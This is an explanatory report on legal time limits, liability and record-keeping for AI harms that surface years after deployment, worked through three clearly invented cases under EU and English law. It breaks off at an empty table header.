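# Designing accountability for AI harms that surface years after deployment

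## Why late-surfacing AI harms go untraced and unpaid

Late-surfacing harm first occurs or comes to light years after someone used or supplied the AI system behind it. Accountability requires someone to trace the harm, by establishing which system was involved, what it did and whether that caused the damage, and someone to pay for it. Both get harder each year because organisations routinely delete files, replace software, change insurers and go out of business.

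Courts and insurers faced this problem before AI, in diseases that appear decades after exposure to a dangerous material. Drug regulators face it when a side effect emerges only after a medicine has gone on sale. Much less work exists on the problem in AI. Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that research on responsible AI has concentrated on predicting and preventing harm, with comparatively little on who should compensate whom when prevention fails.

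### Three kinds of harm and three invented cases

Harms can surface late for different reasons, so a rule that helps one victim may be useless to another. From here on, this report uses three invented cases to illustrate these differences.

Lawyers call an injury latent when it has begun in the body or mind but nobody can notice it yet. For example, in 2027 a hospital's AI system rates a woman's mammogram, a breast X-ray used to screen for cancer, as normal. The radiologist agrees, and a small tumour keeps growing.

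A dormant defect injures nobody, even invisibly, until something breaks. Suppose that in 2027 a small firm uses an AI coding assistant to write a library (ready-made code that other programmers build into their products) for reading temperature sensors. The library mishandles one rare reading, and several makers of home heating controllers adopt it. In 2032 a sensor produces that reading, a controller leaves a burner on, and a house catches fire. Before the fire, there was a defect in the product but no victim and no medical file, so nobody had a particular reason to keep evidence. The homeowner had no injury to detect during those years, whereas a doctor could in principle have found the patient's tumour in 2029.

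A loss can also be complete from the start but go unnoticed. In 2027 a man of 45 asks his pension company's AI adviser whether to give up a workplace pension that guarantees an income for life for a lump sum to invest. The advice leaves out most of the guarantee's value, and he makes the transfer. He is worse off immediately but doesn't find out until 2047, when he retires and his income falls well short of what he gave up. Any competent accountant could have spotted the mistake during those twenty years, but he had no reason to ask one.

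The numbers in the mammogram case are also invented. A national screening programme reads one million scans with AI. Radiologists miss 2.5 cancers per 1,000 scans with the AI, compared with 2.0 without it. That makes 2,500 missed cancers instead of 2,000, or 500 extra. At a single clinic that reads 10,000 scans a year, the difference is 25 missed cancers against 20, which few doctors would notice. The 500 is a net figure, since the AI may catch some tumours that radiologists alone would have missed and miss others that they would have caught. With a real system, radiologists might well miss fewer cancers than they would without it.

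### Who might owe the victim money

An AI-assisted decision usually involves two organisations. The provider develops the AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it in its work. In the mammogram example, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the hospital. A victim may have a claim against either or both, on different legal grounds.

One ground is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The patient would have to show that the hospital did something a careful hospital would not have done, and that her illness is worse as a result. Under strict liability, or liability without fault, she need not show carelessness, but she must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the American version of this rule to mass production. A person injured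 by an exploding soft-drink bottle had little hope of proving what had gone wrong on the assembly line, so courts stopped requiring that proof. The same reasoning would seem to apply more strongly if the assembly line had closed six years ago, because the evidence would be even harder to find.

However, strict liability covers less than its name suggests. According to Sharkey, most American courts now decide whether a product's design is defective by weighing its benefits against its risks, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. They also exclude professional services, such as those of physicians and accountants, from strict liability. Reading a scan and advising on a pension are traditionally professional services, but it is unsettled whether they still count as services when software performs them. In 2024, Sharkey argued that courts should classify AI as a product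 because it can do harm on such a large scale. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, are more cautious. They expect any uniform rule for AI to prove unworkable more often than not, and would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on how the AI is used. The three cases above fit this later view better, because a heating controller is clearly a product, while the pension advice looks like an adviser's work done by a machine.

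European law has moved further towards treating AI as a product. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers, including developers of software and AI, liable for certain damage from defective products even when they are not at fault. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026.

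The European Union's Directive (2024) covers only "certain damage": death and personal injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. The patient and the homeowner can therefore rely on it, but the pensioner cannot, because his is a pure economic loss, meaning lost money with no injury or damaged property behind it. The recitals expressly leave such losses to other branches of law, so he would have to sue in contract or negligence under national rules. The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for another attempt.

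Victims also have to bring each of these claims in time. A limitation period is the time a victim has to sue, and the law often counts it from the day the victim discovered the harm or should have discovered it. A period that starts then does little damage to people whose harm surfaces late. The greater danger to them is the longstop, an outer limit that ends the claim whether or not the victim could have known of the harm (known as a statute of repose in American law and an expiry period in EU law). Legislators set longstops because products age and safety standards rise, and the Directive's drafters thought it unreasonable to hold a manufacturer liable for an old product indefinitely.

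### What asbestos shows, and how little AI evidence there is

Asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral that industry used heavily between 1950 and 1980, is the model case of latent injury. Workers who inhaled its fibres can develop mesothelioma, a cancer that is almost always fatal. *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*, from the British workplace safety regulator HSE, reports that the disease typically appears at least 30 years after first exposure and killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024. By the time the disease appears, a former builder may have worked for several employers and handled the products of many manufacturers. In the United States, *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) counted about 730,000 claimants and at least 8,400 defendants through 2002. At least 73 of the companies that faced large numbers of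 claims had filed for bankruptcy by mid-2004. Claimants received about 42 cents of every dollar spent on the litigation. Nine in ten new claims came from people with noncancerous injuries, many of them apparently still able to live normally, which raised the fear that the money would run out before future cancer patients fell ill. Insurers can be as hard to find as employers, because some historic records of workplace policies have been lost or destroyed, as the British *ELCOP review 2009* acknowledges.

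AI harms are harder to trace than asbestos harms in one way, but could be easier in another. Mesothelioma points strongly to asbestos, so the diagnosis itself provides much of the evidence, whereas a cancer missed by an AI system looks the same as one missed by a radiologist. But nobody recorded the fibres each worker inhaled, while a computer system can record every decision at modest cost if someone sets it up to do so.

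There is not yet a record of AI victims comparable to the asbestos figures. Radiologists read scans with AI, programmers ship code it wrote, and people ask chatbots what to do with their savings, all on a large scale, but there are very few documented cases in which the harm came to light years later. In the individual case Tran describes, ChatGPT falsely implicated an Australian mayor in a bribery scandal, and he learned of it within months of the chatbot's release. Tran reports that major insurers have also started with harms where it is fairly easy to say who lost what, and are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors.

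This scarcity is weak evidence either way. It may mean that people usually catch and correct AI errors before they do damage. But AI has been in widespread use for only a few years, and a count of asbestos victims a few years after the first factories opened would also have been close to zero. The argument for acting before the victims appear therefore depends on the need for records rather than the number of victims, because a record that nobody makes in 2027 will not be available in 2033, whatever a court or parliament decides in the meantime.

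### One patient, from 2027 to 2033

The invented patient is 70 when she has her scan in March 2027. It is her last, because the screening programme stops inviting women at that age. The provider, a European start-up, put its system on the market two months earlier, so the Product Liability Directive applies. In November 2032 she finds a lump, and the cancer has spread. Early in 2033 a specialist looks at the old images and sees that the tumour was already visible. The patient goes to a lawyer that summer. Five things then go wrong, any one of which might defeat her claim.

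**The records no longer exist.** The hospital kept the images but deleted the AI system's score, version number and settings when it moved to a new archive in 2029. The radiologist's report survives, but it is marked "normal" and has no mention of AI. Her lawyer cannot tell whether the system marked the tumour and the radiologist overruled it, which would suggest the hospital was responsible, or the system missed it, which would suggest the provider was. Under the European Union's Directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only if it is "at the defendant's disposal".

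**The model is retired.** An expert who had the images would also need the 2027 version of the system to test whether it detects the tumour, but the provider replaced that version in 2028 and did not keep a copy. The new version flags the tumour immediately, but this proves little. The Directive rules out calling a product defective solely because a better one came along later, and the new version's behaviour is a poor guide to the old one's.

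**The claim against the hospital is out of time.** In this example, national law sets a five-year longstop for medical negligence claims, counted from the treatment. The patient's right to sue the hospital ended in March 2032, eight months before she found the lump. The Directive's limits are longer, so her claim against the provider is still in time.

**The insurance has lapsed.** The provider had liability insurance in 2027, but the policy covered only claims made while it was in force, and the provider let it lapse in 2030 to save money. Her lawyer has trouble even learning the insurer's name. For illnesses contracted at work, British insurers run the Employers' Liability Tracing Office (ELTO), which traces employers' insurers and reports an overall success rate of 91.4% for 2025. Its database holds employers' liability policies, so it can't help a patient find the insurer that covered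 a software company's product.

**The company is gone.** The start-up ran out of money and its owners dissolved it in 2031. The patient still has time to sue the start-up, but it no longer exists, and the deadline for suing the hospital has passed. British asbestos victims were in much the same position when their employer had closed and nobody could find its insurer, and Parliament created a payment scheme for them in 2014. The *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme annual statistics April 2014 to March 2025* put total payments at £335.1 million. The Directive allows, but does not require, member states to use or set up similar schemes for people injured by defective products whose manufacturers are insolvent or no longer exist.

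## Setting time limits for claims

Time limits come first in the design because they determine how long everything else has to last. If the patient can sue until 2052, someone has to keep the record of her 2027 scan, a copy of the model and some means of paying her until then. If her right to sue ends in 2032, most organisations will have little reason to keep the files and will delete them in 2033.

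### When the clock starts and what stops it

A limitation period can start when the defendant acts, when the damage occurs, or when the victim discovers it. All three happen on the same day when a ladder breaks and someone falls, but they are years apart in the hypothetical cases.

If the law gives each victim three years to sue, only a period that starts at discovery leaves all three able to do so. If the period starts with the act, in 2027, it ends in 2030, before any of them has noticed anything. If it starts with the damage, the homeowner has until 2035, because the house caught fire in 2032. The pensioner's time still ends in 2030, 17 years before he finds out, because he became worse off on the day he gave up his guaranteed income. Nobody can determine the patient's deadline, because no doctor can name the day on which the untreated tumour first harmed her.

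Lawmakers then have to define discovery. They usually include what the victim ought reasonably to have known, so that nobody can extend the time limit by avoiding information. They also have to decide which facts matter. A woman who finds a lump knows that she is ill, but not that anyone missed the tumour on a scan five years earlier, let alone that software was involved. If the period starts when she finds the lump, she may spend much of it finding out whom to sue. If it starts only when she could have identified the defendant, the software provider may remain exposed to claims for years when nobody tells patients that its product was used. The provider therefore has a modest reason to want patients told, because the period would start sooner.

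Starting a lawsuit normally stops the limitation period from running. Many legal systems also suspend the period while the victim is a child, while the two sides are negotiating, or while the defendant is hiding the facts. A longstop is a final deadline that runs alongside the ordinary period and usually has few such exceptions. It starts on the date of an act by the defendant, such as putting a product on sale, so it can expire before the injury happens.

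### Limitation and repose in American law

The discovery rule in American federal law goes back to *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). Urie had worked on steam locomotives for some thirty years, breathing in silica dust from the sand that engines spread on the rails for grip. He became too ill to work in 1940, learned that he had silicosis, a lung disease, and sued in 1941 under a statute with a three-year time limit. The railroad argued that he must have had the disease before November 1938 and so had sued too late. The Supreme Court refused to hold his "blameless ignorance" against him and counted the three years from when the disease showed itself. It also declined to treat every breath of dust as a separate injury with its own time limit. That would have restricted his claim to the harm from his last few years at work. Courts may face a similar choice when someone has taken bad advice from the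 same chatbot every week for ten years.

Discovering a harm does not help a victim whose claim is already barred by a statute of repose. CTS, an electronics company, ran a plant in Asheville, North Carolina, until 1985 and sold the site in 1987. In 2009 people living on or near it learned that industrial solvents had contaminated their well water, and they sued two years later. State law ended such claims ten years after the defendant's last act, which meant 1997. The residents relied on a federal environmental law that made state limitation periods in pollution cases run from discovery. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014) the Supreme Court held that this law changed statutes of limitations but not statutes of repose, so the residents had lost their claims 12 years before they learned of the pollution. The Court reasoned that a statute of limitations is meant to make people pursue claims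 promptly once they can, so it makes sense for the period to start when they learn of the harm. A statute of repose is meant to free the defendant from liability after a set time, regardless of what the victim knows.

State legislatures can soften the rule. Texas, for example, generally ends product claims 15 years after the sale but makes an exception for diseases whose symptoms appear later. Congress could also act. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a further bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability over the misuse of advanced models. A bill that creates a new federal claim can set its own time limits. But if a bill leaves victims to sue under state law and only adjusts the starting date, *Waldburger*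 suggests that state statutes of repose will still apply unless the bill mentions them.

### The three limits in the Product Liability Directive

Under Article 16 of the European Union's Directive, an injured person has three years to start proceedings. The period starts once she knew, or should reasonably have known, all three of the following facts: that she had suffered damage, that the product was defective, and which company could be liable for it. The patient knew of her cancer in November 2032, but nobody told her until early 2033 that the tumour was already visible in 2027, and she had no reason to suspect a software company until her lawyer started asking questions. Her three years therefore end in early 2036 at the earliest.

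Article 17 adds the longstop. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the provider placed the product on the market, in January 2037, unless she has started proceedings by then. If she could not do so because a personal injury was slow to emerge, the limit is 25 years, which moves the date to January 2052. The 1985 directive gives every victim ten years, with no exception for latent injuries. It still governs products that companies placed on the market before 9 December 2026, which include most AI products now in use. If a hospital used a screening system that went on sale in 2025, its patients' claims against the provider under that directive expire in 2035, however slowly their injuries emerge.

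The EU's Court of Justice recently examined the older limits in a case about a vaccine. According to Dilworth (2026), in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*, the claimant, LF, received the vaccine in March 2003 and reported symptoms from 2004. Medical examinations in 2008 found a muscle condition indicating residual aluminium from a vaccine. Because LF's illness was progressive, it was unclear when the damage was complete enough for the three years to start. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, proposed the date on which the illness stops evolving, according to FRA's *CJEU Case C-338/24 [LF] / Opinion*. The judges rejected this and, in Dilworth's account, kept the start date tied to the claimant's knowledge of the damage, the defect and the producer. The three years may therefore already be running while a patient is in treatment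 for a cancer that is still spreading.

The Court also upheld the ten-year longstop. According to Mondaq's *Sanofi Pasteur SA an important ECJ ruling on defective products*, it found that the limit struck a legitimate balance between consumer protection and legal certainty, even where the injury is progressive. Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive* gives two of the reasons. Strict liability already burdens manufacturers more than ordinary liability does, so it needs limits to avoid holding back technical development. Claimants can also protect themselves by suing within the ten years, if necessary only for a declaration that the manufacturer is liable. LF, who was ill within a year or so and had a medical finding by the fifth, could fairly be expected to do this. But a claimant whose first symptom appears in year 12 would have had no reason to sue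 in time, which is presumably why the EU legislature wrote the exception.

Victims will sue under the national laws that implement the Directive, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026. The Directive forbids shorter or longer periods, so the limits of three, ten and 25 years should be the same in every member state. In Poland, for instance, Bird & Bird's *Extending the limitation period in product liability claims* expects Article 17 to change the existing limits. But each country keeps its own rules on what suspends or interrupts the three-year period, and these can give a victim months or years longer to claim. Victims face a bigger problem if their parliament misses the deadline. A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so the patient could not simply rely on it against the provider. She would have to persuade a court to interpret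 older national law in line with the Directive, or claim against the state for missing the deadline.

### Latent injuries and dormant defects

The 25-year period depends on the latency of "a personal injury", which the Directive's recitals explain as symptoms that medical evidence shows are slow to emerge. The patient seems to qualify, because the untreated tumour was doing damage she could not feel. Latency matters here only as the reason she could not sue, and a patient with a "normal" result has no reason to ask for a second reading, so a provider would have a poor argument if it objected that the tumour was visible on the scan all along.

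The homeowner is in a different position. If the controller went on sale in January 2028, the ten years end in January 2038, and a claim for the 2032 fire is in time. But suppose the sensor does not produce its rare reading until 2040, when the burner stays on and the fire seriously burns someone in the house. Nobody could have sued by 2038 because nobody had yet been hurt, and since burns are obvious immediately, the injury was never latent. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the claim comes two years too late, even if the defect was in the code from the first day. Damage to the house never qualifies for the 25 years, because the exception covers only personal injury.

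A court could stretch the wording by treating an injury that has not yet happened as latent. The recital on symptoms makes that difficult, and so does the article's structure, since an exception for every late harm would leave little of the ten-year rule. The distinction makes more sense for machines than for software. A machine that fails after 12 years has often just worn out, and a long exception would invite arguments about maintenance and age. Software does not wear out. The faulty line in the sensor library is the same in 2040 as in 2027, so the usual reason for treating old products leniently is weak here.

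### A hosted model that changes every month

It is easy to count ten years from the day a heating controller went on the market, because it leaves the factory once. But many AI models run on the provider's servers, where the provider can change them overnight. They are still products, because recital 13, as reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, expressly includes software that customers use over a network or as a service.

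Suppose a provider launches a hosted screening model in January 2027 and updates it on the first of every month. If the whole service counts as one product, the ten-year period ends in January 2037. A woman screened in June 2036 would have seven months to sue, or until 2052 if her injury was latent. A woman screened in 2038 might have no claim at all. The ten years would have ended before her scan, and the exception for latent injuries may not help her, because she could not have sued by 2037 even if her injury had been obvious as soon as it occurred.

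Article 17(1)(b) restarts the ten-year period when someone has made a substantial modification. The more natural reading is therefore that the period starts at launch and restarts only with such a modification, not with every monthly release. Treating each release as a new product would give both women ten years from the release used to read their scans. That reading is attractive because every release can contain faults that the previous one did not, but under it the legislature would not have needed a special rule for substantial modifications. No court has yet had the chance to decide.

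Article 4(18) of the Directive defines a substantial modification by referring first to product-safety law, which for high-risk AI systems is the EU's AI Act. Under Recital 128 of the Act, a system counts as new when its intended purpose changes, or when a change such as a different software architecture may affect its compliance with the rules. Changes from continued learning do not count if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed before the system went on the market. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, the Directive applies its own two-part test. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

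An update that makes the screening model slightly better at finding small tumours would therefore probably not restart the time limit, while a replacement with a different architecture probably would. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose models and agents is harder to define, so a change in their purpose will be harder to prove. Restarting the time limit also creates an awkward incentive, because a provider that plans its updates carefully and includes them in its first assessment will have fewer restarts than one that improvises, leaving its later customers less time to sue.

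Restarting the clock helps only people harmed by the modified version. The hypothetical patient's scan went through the March 2027 version, so a substantial modification in 2030 would not help her. For people harmed later, Article 17 seems to restart the clock for the entire product, including unchanged parts. The American law on small aircraft, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, is more precise. It ends most claims against manufacturers 18 years after delivery, but a replacement part starts its own 18-year period for harm it causes. A similar rule could work for software if providers could show which component changed and when.

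Whether the product was defective is a separate question, and there the Directive takes full account of the provider's continuing control. Courts normally judge safety as of the day the product went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, Article 7(2)(e) has them judge it as of the day that control ended. For a hosted model, this may be the day the provider switches it off. Article 11(2) also removes the familiar defence that the model was sound at launch when the fault came from a later update within the provider's control, or from its failure to supply an update that safety required.

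Neither article moves the longstop. If an update in 2038 makes the hosted model miss more tumours, the provider is responsible for the fault. But if the clock has run since launch, the claims expired in 2037, before the fault existed. The victims' best reply is that the update was a substantial modification, because it increased the risk and worsened the model's performance in a way nobody foresaw. That argument might well succeed, but it is not available when the provider's fault was a failure to act, such as leaving a known problem unrepaired, because there is then no update to count as a modification.

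A hospital can address this in its contract without waiting for the courts to settle it. Article 15 prevents contracts from reducing the provider's liability to an injured person, but a provider can promise more. The hospital could require the provider to accept claims for a fixed number of years after each scan, regardless of when the service launched. Both sides can record the date of a scan, and using that date avoids any argument over which update was substantial.

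### Financial losses and the English rules

Since Article 6 excludes the pensioner's purely financial loss, he needs a claim in negligence or contract, or a complaint scheme. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, has analysed how existing English law would handle AI harm. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* explains that the taskforce approaches economic losses through professional negligence and negligent misstatement, which is carelessly giving someone false information to rely on. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's conclusion that judges can adapt the common law to AI case by case. Judges have much less freedom over time limits, because Parliament set those by statute.

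That statute is the Limitation Act 1980. A claim for breach of contract lasts six years from the breach, which for the pensioner means until 2033. A negligence claim lasts six years from the damage, which probably happened on the day of the transfer. In *Shore v Sedgwick Financial Services* (2008) the Court of Appeal reached that conclusion about a man who had left an occupational pension for a riskier arrangement. Section 14A also gives victims of latent damage three years from the day they knew or should have known the essential facts. It covers negligence claims other than those for personal injury, which have their own rules, and does not cover contract claims. Section 14B ends the claim 15 years after the careless act. The pensioner took the advice in 2027, so his claim expires in 2042, five years before he retires and sees the shortfall. Section 32 would lift the 15-year limit if the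 company had deliberately hidden the error from him, but a miscalculation by an AI adviser is not in itself concealment.

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints between consumers and financial firms without a court, has traditionally been more generous. Its rules let a customer complain within six years of the event or within three years of when he knew, or should have known, that he had cause to complain, whichever was later. There was no absolute limit, so the pensioner would have until 2050. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed an absolute limit of ten years and said the financial regulator could make exceptions. Unless an exception covered pensions, he would have to complain by 2037, when he would be 55 and perhaps still a decade from drawing his pension. Pensions are the clearest candidate for an exception, since customers often find out whether the advice was good only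 when they retire. Anyone handling a real complaint would need to check whether the ten-year limit has taken effect and what exceptions apply.

English law gives people with physical injuries more time to sue. They have three years from the date of knowledge to sue in negligence, the court can allow more, and there is no longstop. Under these rules, the patient in the invented case could still sue the hospital in 2033, although her claim had already ended under that case's five-year limit. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 allows claims without proof of fault, but Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) explains that this right ends ten years after the product went into circulation, and no court can extend that period.

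A negligence claim in English law can therefore outlast strict liability in the same case where the Directive fails. If the dormant defect causes a fire in 2040, the burned occupant has three years from then to sue, and the owner can sue over the house until at least 2042. They would have to prove that a programmer was careless in 2027, which may be difficult so long afterwards. The Directive leaves such fault claims to national law, so they may also remain open in some EU countries.

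### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the 1987 Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) includes the concern that victims of latent defects in emerging technologies may have no claim, because courts assess defects as of the date of supply. Freshfields notes another question in the same document: whether repeated updates make it hard to say when the longstop begins.

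The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products, however companies deliver them. It would also extend the ten-year longstop to 25 years "in cases of latent harm" and restart it when a producer substantially modifies the product. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, with a final report due in late 2027.

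This is close to the EU model, but much depends on how the final law defines "latent harm". If the term covers only injuries already under way in the body, someone injured by a dormant defect in year 12 will have no remedy under the Act, as seems to be the case under the Directive. If it includes harm that has not happened yet, the proposal goes considerably further than EU law. The restart raises the same difficulties with monthly updates. None of the main proposals would help the pensioner, because they extend compensation to psychiatric harm, lost data and property used both privately and professionally, but not to purely financial losses. A patient in Belfast may also have different rights from one in London, because Northern Ireland is due to adopt the Directive itself by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

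### How long the longstop should be

Companies have reasonable grounds for wanting an end date. Witnesses forget and die, and documents disappear. A court in 2050 may struggle to judge what a careful developer would have done in 2027 without being influenced by what came later. Insurers find it hard to price coverage that lasts for decades, and investors are reluctant to buy a company that may owe money for products it stopped selling long ago. In *Application of limitation periods under the PLD*, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran warns that the EU's 25-year period could undermine the legal certainty that the old regime provided.

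On the other side, Fletchers Solicitors, an English firm that acts only for claimants, argues in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) for a 25-year limit for latent injuries, which it notes would still be finite. In the firm's experience, claims regularly expire before anyone has discovered the injury, diagnosed it or linked it to the product. It adds that a strict longstop weakens group claims, since many potential members are out of time before they speak to a lawyer, and lets defendants argue about dates instead of defects. Fletchers has an obvious interest in the outcome and gives no figure for how often claims expire this way, but it is unjust for people to lose a claim before they could have known they had one, even if that happens rarely.

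Stale evidence is a weaker reason for time limits on claims about AI than on claims about most products. Memories of a 2027 scan will fade, but stored copies of the image, the output and the model will last if somebody keeps them. The longstop will partly determine whether anybody does, since a company has little reason to pay for storage once nobody can sue it. A legislature that chooses ten years because evidence disappears may therefore make that loss more likely. But allowing claims for 25 years while letting companies delete their records after ten would lead to trials full of guesswork.

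The fear of hindsight is also a weaker concern than it first appears because other rules already address it. Besides its rule about better products that come later, the Directive lets manufacturers defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may withdraw this defence for some products. For a hosted model, that time includes the years in which the provider stayed in control, and it is hard to see why a provider should be excused for missing what it could have learned while still running the model.

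The objections about insurance and finality are more serious. A right to claim until 2052 is worth little against a start-up that dissolved in 2031, so the cost of long liability will fall mainly on the companies that survive, including importers and manufacturers who built someone else's software into their own products. That may discourage cautious, established firms more than reckless new ones. This is a reason to pair a long limit with insurance or a fund, but it hardly justifies letting the patient's claim expire before she finds the lump.

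Even a limit of 25 years from the sale of the asbestos would have excluded the typical mesothelioma victim, because the disease takes 30 years or more to appear. There is no comparable figure for AI, and the right length probably differs between uses. Many missed cancers will become apparent within ten years, whereas the harm from bad pension advice to a young worker can take forty. A longstop of about 25 years from the date of use seems defensible for personal injury, including injury from dormant software defects. For pension advice, it would make more sense to count from the date the customer first draws the pension.

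### The three cases under each rule

The dates below assume that the patient learned the essential facts in early 2033, that investigators traced the homeowner's fire to the controller in 2033, and that the pensioner learned of his loss in 2047.

| Rule | Patient | Homeowner | Pensioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years from discovery, with no longstop | Can sue until 2036 | Can sue until 2036 | Can sue until 2050 |
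| Ten-year statute of repose, from the defendant's last act | In time; outer limit 2037 | In time; outer limit 2037 for the library's maker, 2038 for the controller's | Too late after 2037 |
| Directive, three years from knowledge | Until early 2036 at the soonest | Until 2036 | No claim, as the loss is purely financial |
| Directive, ten years from the market date | Outer limit January 2037 | Outer limit January 2038; a fire in 2040 is too late | No claim |
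| Directive, 25 years for latent personal injury | Outer limit January 2052, if latency prevented an earlier claim | Appears not to apply, even if a fire in 2040 injures someone | No claim |
| English negligence law | Until 2036, or later if the court allows; no longstop | For the house, until 2038; a fire in 2040 leaves until at least 2042 | Too late after 2042 |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Until 2036, if the AI system counts as a product | Until 2036; a fire in 2040 is too late | No claim |
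| Law Commission proposals | Outer limit 2052 for latent harm | Outer limit 2038, unless "latent harm" includes dormant defects or a substantial modification restarts the clock | No claim under the main proposals |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Not available | Not available | Until 2050 without a longstop; until 2037 under the Treasury's proposed limit, unless an exception applies |

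## Recording AI-assisted decisions and keeping the records

The patient may have until January 2052 to sue the provider, but the hospital deleted the AI system's data in 2029. The hospital should have made and kept a decision record, the stored account of one AI-assisted decision.

### What to put in the record

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system in use, such as its outputs, from records about the system, such as test results and approvals. A decision record consists mainly of the first kind, with enough identifiers to find the matching tests and approvals.

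| Field | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Input, or a pointer to where it is stored | What the system had to work with, such as a blurred image or a wrong date of birth |
| Exact model version and host | Which release to examine, who ran it, and who else it may have harmed |
| System prompt (standing instructions to a language model) | Whether the fault lay in the instructions rather than the model |
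| Retrieved documents (texts the system looked up) | Whether it relied on an outdated or irrelevant source |
| Sampling settings (how much chance affects the wording) and alert thresholds | Whether the output was typical, and who chose the settings |
| Output | What the system produced, including scores too low to trigger a warning |
| What the human saw and did | Whether a person followed the output, overruled it or never looked at it |
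| Time | The order of events, and which version and rules applied |
| Link to the affected person | Whose decision it was, and whom to warn if the version proves faulty |

A screening system has no system prompt and looks nothing up, so its records are short. The pension adviser needs every field.

The threshold could determine whom the patient sues. Suppose the system scored her scan 58 out of 100 and showed a warning only at 60 or above. If the provider set the threshold at 60, the missed tumour suggests a fault in the provider's design. If the hospital raised it from 50 to reduce false alarms, the hospital would have to justify that change. A record that contains only the words "no finding" is consistent with both possibilities. A click on "normal" is also ambiguous, because the radiologist may have studied the system's mark and disagreed, or may never have opened the window that displayed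 it.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) arrive at a similar list by imagining two investigations. In one, a bank's chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. In the other, doctors have been slow to follow up abnormal test results after using an AI assistant to write their notes. Both organisations need to know which version, prompt templates and settings were in use at the time. The bank gives updates to some customers before others, so the date alone doesn't identify the version. The health system also needs to know how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits. Ojewale and colleagues would record who approved each change and why, since many organisations scatter these details across configuration files, engineers' tracking tools and email threads.

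### What the law requires

The EU AI Act will require companies to keep documentation about a high-risk AI system for much longer than the system's logs. "High-risk" covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment. Under *Article 18*, the provider must keep the system's technical documentation and quality-management papers available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The minimum for logs, which are the events a system records automatically, is six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the text for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* has the same minimum for deployers. Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs under their own control.

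Both articles also require a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and six months is hard to justify for a system that looks for slow-growing tumours. A regulator could reasonably insist on decades. But other laws, particularly data protection law, can override both duties, and organisations tend to plan around six months because it is the only figure in the text. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* already treats six months as the legal baseline for retention schedules.

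The rules on what to record are just as loose. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems. A hospital could arguably comply with a log that shows the system ran normally in March 2027 but contains nothing about any particular patient.

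The patient's scan predates even these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would include a screening system approved as a medical device. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit went on the market, so a provider that launched a model in January 2027 could still sell new copies in 2035 with no duty to log. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, which may help patients of public hospitals.

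The exemptions may grow because the same law, published as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit the duties in Articles 12, 18 and 19 for products whose own safety rules protect people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. This power doesn't cover Article 26, so the hospital's six-month requirement should still apply.

Older rules fill part of the gap. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for 10 years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 years for implants. National rules on patient records vary widely, but they clearly protect the images and the radiologist's report. An AI score less clearly belongs to the patient's record, and a hospital may well treat it as technical data. The strictest of these rules comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority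 (FCA), which requires firms to keep their records on the suitability of a pension transfer indefinitely, although these may show the reasons for the advice without identifying the software behind it.

| Rule | Who keeps what | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
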